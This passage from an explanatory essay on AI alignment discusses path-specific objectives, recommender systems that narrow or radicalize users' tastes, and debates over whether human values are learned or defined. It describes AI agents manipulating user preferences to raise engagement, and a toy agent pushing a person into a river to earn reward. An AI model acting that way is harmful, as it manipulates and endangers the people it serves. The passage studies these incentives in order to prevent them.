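| Long-horizon, all three terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender with only the first term pushed its users' tastes into one region. Adding the other terms reduced engagement somewhat but kept users much closer to both baselines. The recommender had trained on those baselines, so its good scores on them were expected. A more useful test replaced the artificial users with the network's imitation of them during training. The three scores still added up to 15.5 with all the terms and 3.4 with the first alone. When the network also did the scoring, it ranked the two recommenders correctly but gave the one with only the first term 7.2 instead of 3.4, so a company relying on it would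 have underestimated the harm.

It is unclear whether any of this applies to real users, and the assumed rule for how they make choices would be hard to get right. A random feed is also an odd way to represent life without a recommender. Changes that a random feed would not have caused count against the system, even if the user would welcome them.

### Ignoring gains that pass through a person

Both fixes are versions of one operation. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary state, $S$, and *delicate* state, $Z$. State is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. The paper's main example is a person's political beliefs, since it would be difficult, and perhaps wrong, to specify which beliefs a machine should promote.

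An ordinary agent values an action $a$ by everything that follows from it, including any gain from the changes it makes to $Z$. A *path-specific objective* values it by

$$\mathcal{U}(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

the total reward if the agent takes $a$ but the delicate state develops as it would have after a default action, $\bar a$. This cuts every path that runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental goal to influence $Z$.

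In a hypothetical example, one article earns 3 clicks today and another 5 later because it narrows the reader's taste. A second article earns 4 clicks and leaves the reader's taste unchanged. An ordinary recommender compares 8 clicks with 4 and shows the first article. A path-specific objective excludes the 5 clicks that result from changing the reader's taste, so a recommender using it compares 3 with 4 and shows the second.

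Designers have to specify $Z_{\bar a}$. They can simulate a default policy, as counterfactual reward learning does with the reward function in place of $Z$. They can also hold $Z$ at its present value, which is current-RF optimization, or use a rule for how $Z$ usually develops. Beyond a single step, experiments can't generally reveal the quantity designers need, because it combines the results of one action with a person shaped by another action. Estimating it requires a simulator or further causal assumptions.

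In a small test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. The long path earns 1. Pushing the person into the river clears the short path, which earns 10. A standard agent pushes the person in. The path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path, because it plans from the current state.

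An agent can still change people's preferences after its incentive to do so is removed. If the first article in the invented case had earned 5 clicks today, the path-specific recommender would have shown it for those clicks alone, and the reader's taste would still have narrowed. In his thesis, Carey uses a broader term, *impact incentive*, for both influence that serves an instrumental goal and influence that is only a side effect. For example, the assistant that turns Derek into a poet gains nothing from the change in his preferences, but it changes them every time.

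Farquhar and colleagues encountered this problem in their second experiment, a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' tastes but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the same subject.

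Their method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom harm it. They add that earlier proposals, including the two fixes, relied on stability without acknowledging it. An isolated piece of reward code may well be stable. People are a harder case. In one of the paper's examples, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalizing. Stability has to be shown empirically, and no experiment could cover every way an agent might behave.

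### Are values learned or defined?

Armstrong doubts the assumption made so far that a person has definite preferences at each moment. In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, he cites a 1950 survey of Americans in which 36% agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States when asked this first, but 73% agreed when they were first asked about American journalists in the Soviet Union. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask what people really believed if their answers would have changed with the order of the questions. They had some attachment to both a free press and national security, and the first question drew their attention to one of the two.

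If accidents like this determine what people value, an agent that controls the accidents can determine it too. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what happens when a pleasant ten-minute conversation and brainwashing become the same thing. People approve of pleasant conversation and condemn brainwashing, but they can't judge a case that is both from their present values alone.

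In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong suggests that a procedure for learning human values partly defines them, although researchers often describe such a procedure as an imperfect way of finding a person's true reward function. He compares two questions. Whether a teapot is orbiting between Earth and Mars has an answer, even if nobody ever finds out. But whether Argentina properly beat England in 1986, with a goal that Maradona scored with his hand, depends on what one means by winning, and no further fact would settle it. He thinks human values are mostly like the football match, so a learning procedure should be judged by whether it defines them well.

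The proof of uninfluenceability rules out influence by the agent, but not by the designers. Suppose one default policy asks about the communist journalists first and another asks about them second. The agent can't influence either of the resulting processes. But for a person whose answer depends on the order, the two processes return opposite reward functions, so the designers choose the reward function when they choose the order.

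Others hold that a person's values are already there to be discovered. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Uninfluenceable learning agents* argued that they are implicit in the algorithm the brain is running, and that although this algorithm can be interpreted in several ways, some interpretations are simpler and more natural than others. The commenter also asked why people whose values appear only at the end of a long process of reflection should care how it comes out, unless they already value that.

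The reply in that discussion distinguished *narrow* values, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's AI systems, from *ambitious* values about how the universe should go in the long run. Narrow values probably exist now, and a machine might infer them from behaviour. Ambitious values take shape only through reflection, so they can't cause present behaviour, and a method that infers them from that behaviour reverses cause and effect. Finding a process of reflection that people trust wouldn't be enough either, because if they trusted it to form their long-term values, they might as well use it directly to decide what the AI should do.

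A reader of Armstrong's (2018) *Defining the ways human values are messy* raised a different objection, attributing most of the messiness to poor foresight. The reader argued that people who could live with each option for a while would form firm preferences that were hard to manipulate. But living with an option changes people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, most often when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Weak and uncertain preferences are the ones in dispute here, and the trial itself might create the firm preference that a person has at the end of it.

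I would expect a real preference to show itself in repeated answers, and there is now some evidence on that.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons over three to five sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. Answers changed least when nearly every consideration favoured one patient, and more when the considerations conflicted.

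Both sides can cite this result. The steady answers suggest there is something to learn, and the unsteady ones occur where Armstrong would expect people to have no settled values. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time, while others varied without any pattern, perhaps because they were tired. A learning process should follow the first kind of change and average out the second, but Keswani and colleagues found that it is hard to tell from choices alone why somebody changed. The sessions spanned two weeks at most, so they also provide little evidence about the slow changes that a long-lived assistant might cause.

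Kanwal and Tran go further than Armstrong. They argue that people construct preferences through interaction, that even asking a question intervenes in this process, and that no system that structures interaction is neutral. They want designers to govern how preferences develop, so that the changes stay coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. This approach addresses the cases of Derek and Bob better than a fixed target does. But it also gives the system an incentive to steer people, which path-specific objectives are meant to remove, and it requires someone to specify what counts as good development.

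Leaving preferences unchanged can also be harmful. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulated people with personal assistants in circumstances that drifted and sometimes changed abruptly. Assistants that held strongly to a fixed set of values slowed people's adaptation and could lock them into values that no longer suited their situation. The model is deliberately abstract, so it supports the concern about lock-in but doesn't show how large the effect would be.

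A default policy can also fail here because people may have no opinion to consult. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change what value words mean in practice. For instance, whether a person or a machine wrote a text became a practical ethical question only once millions of people were using machines to write. Under a default policy without such systems, a person would never have had to form a view on it, just as the user of the office robot would not have thought about vases.
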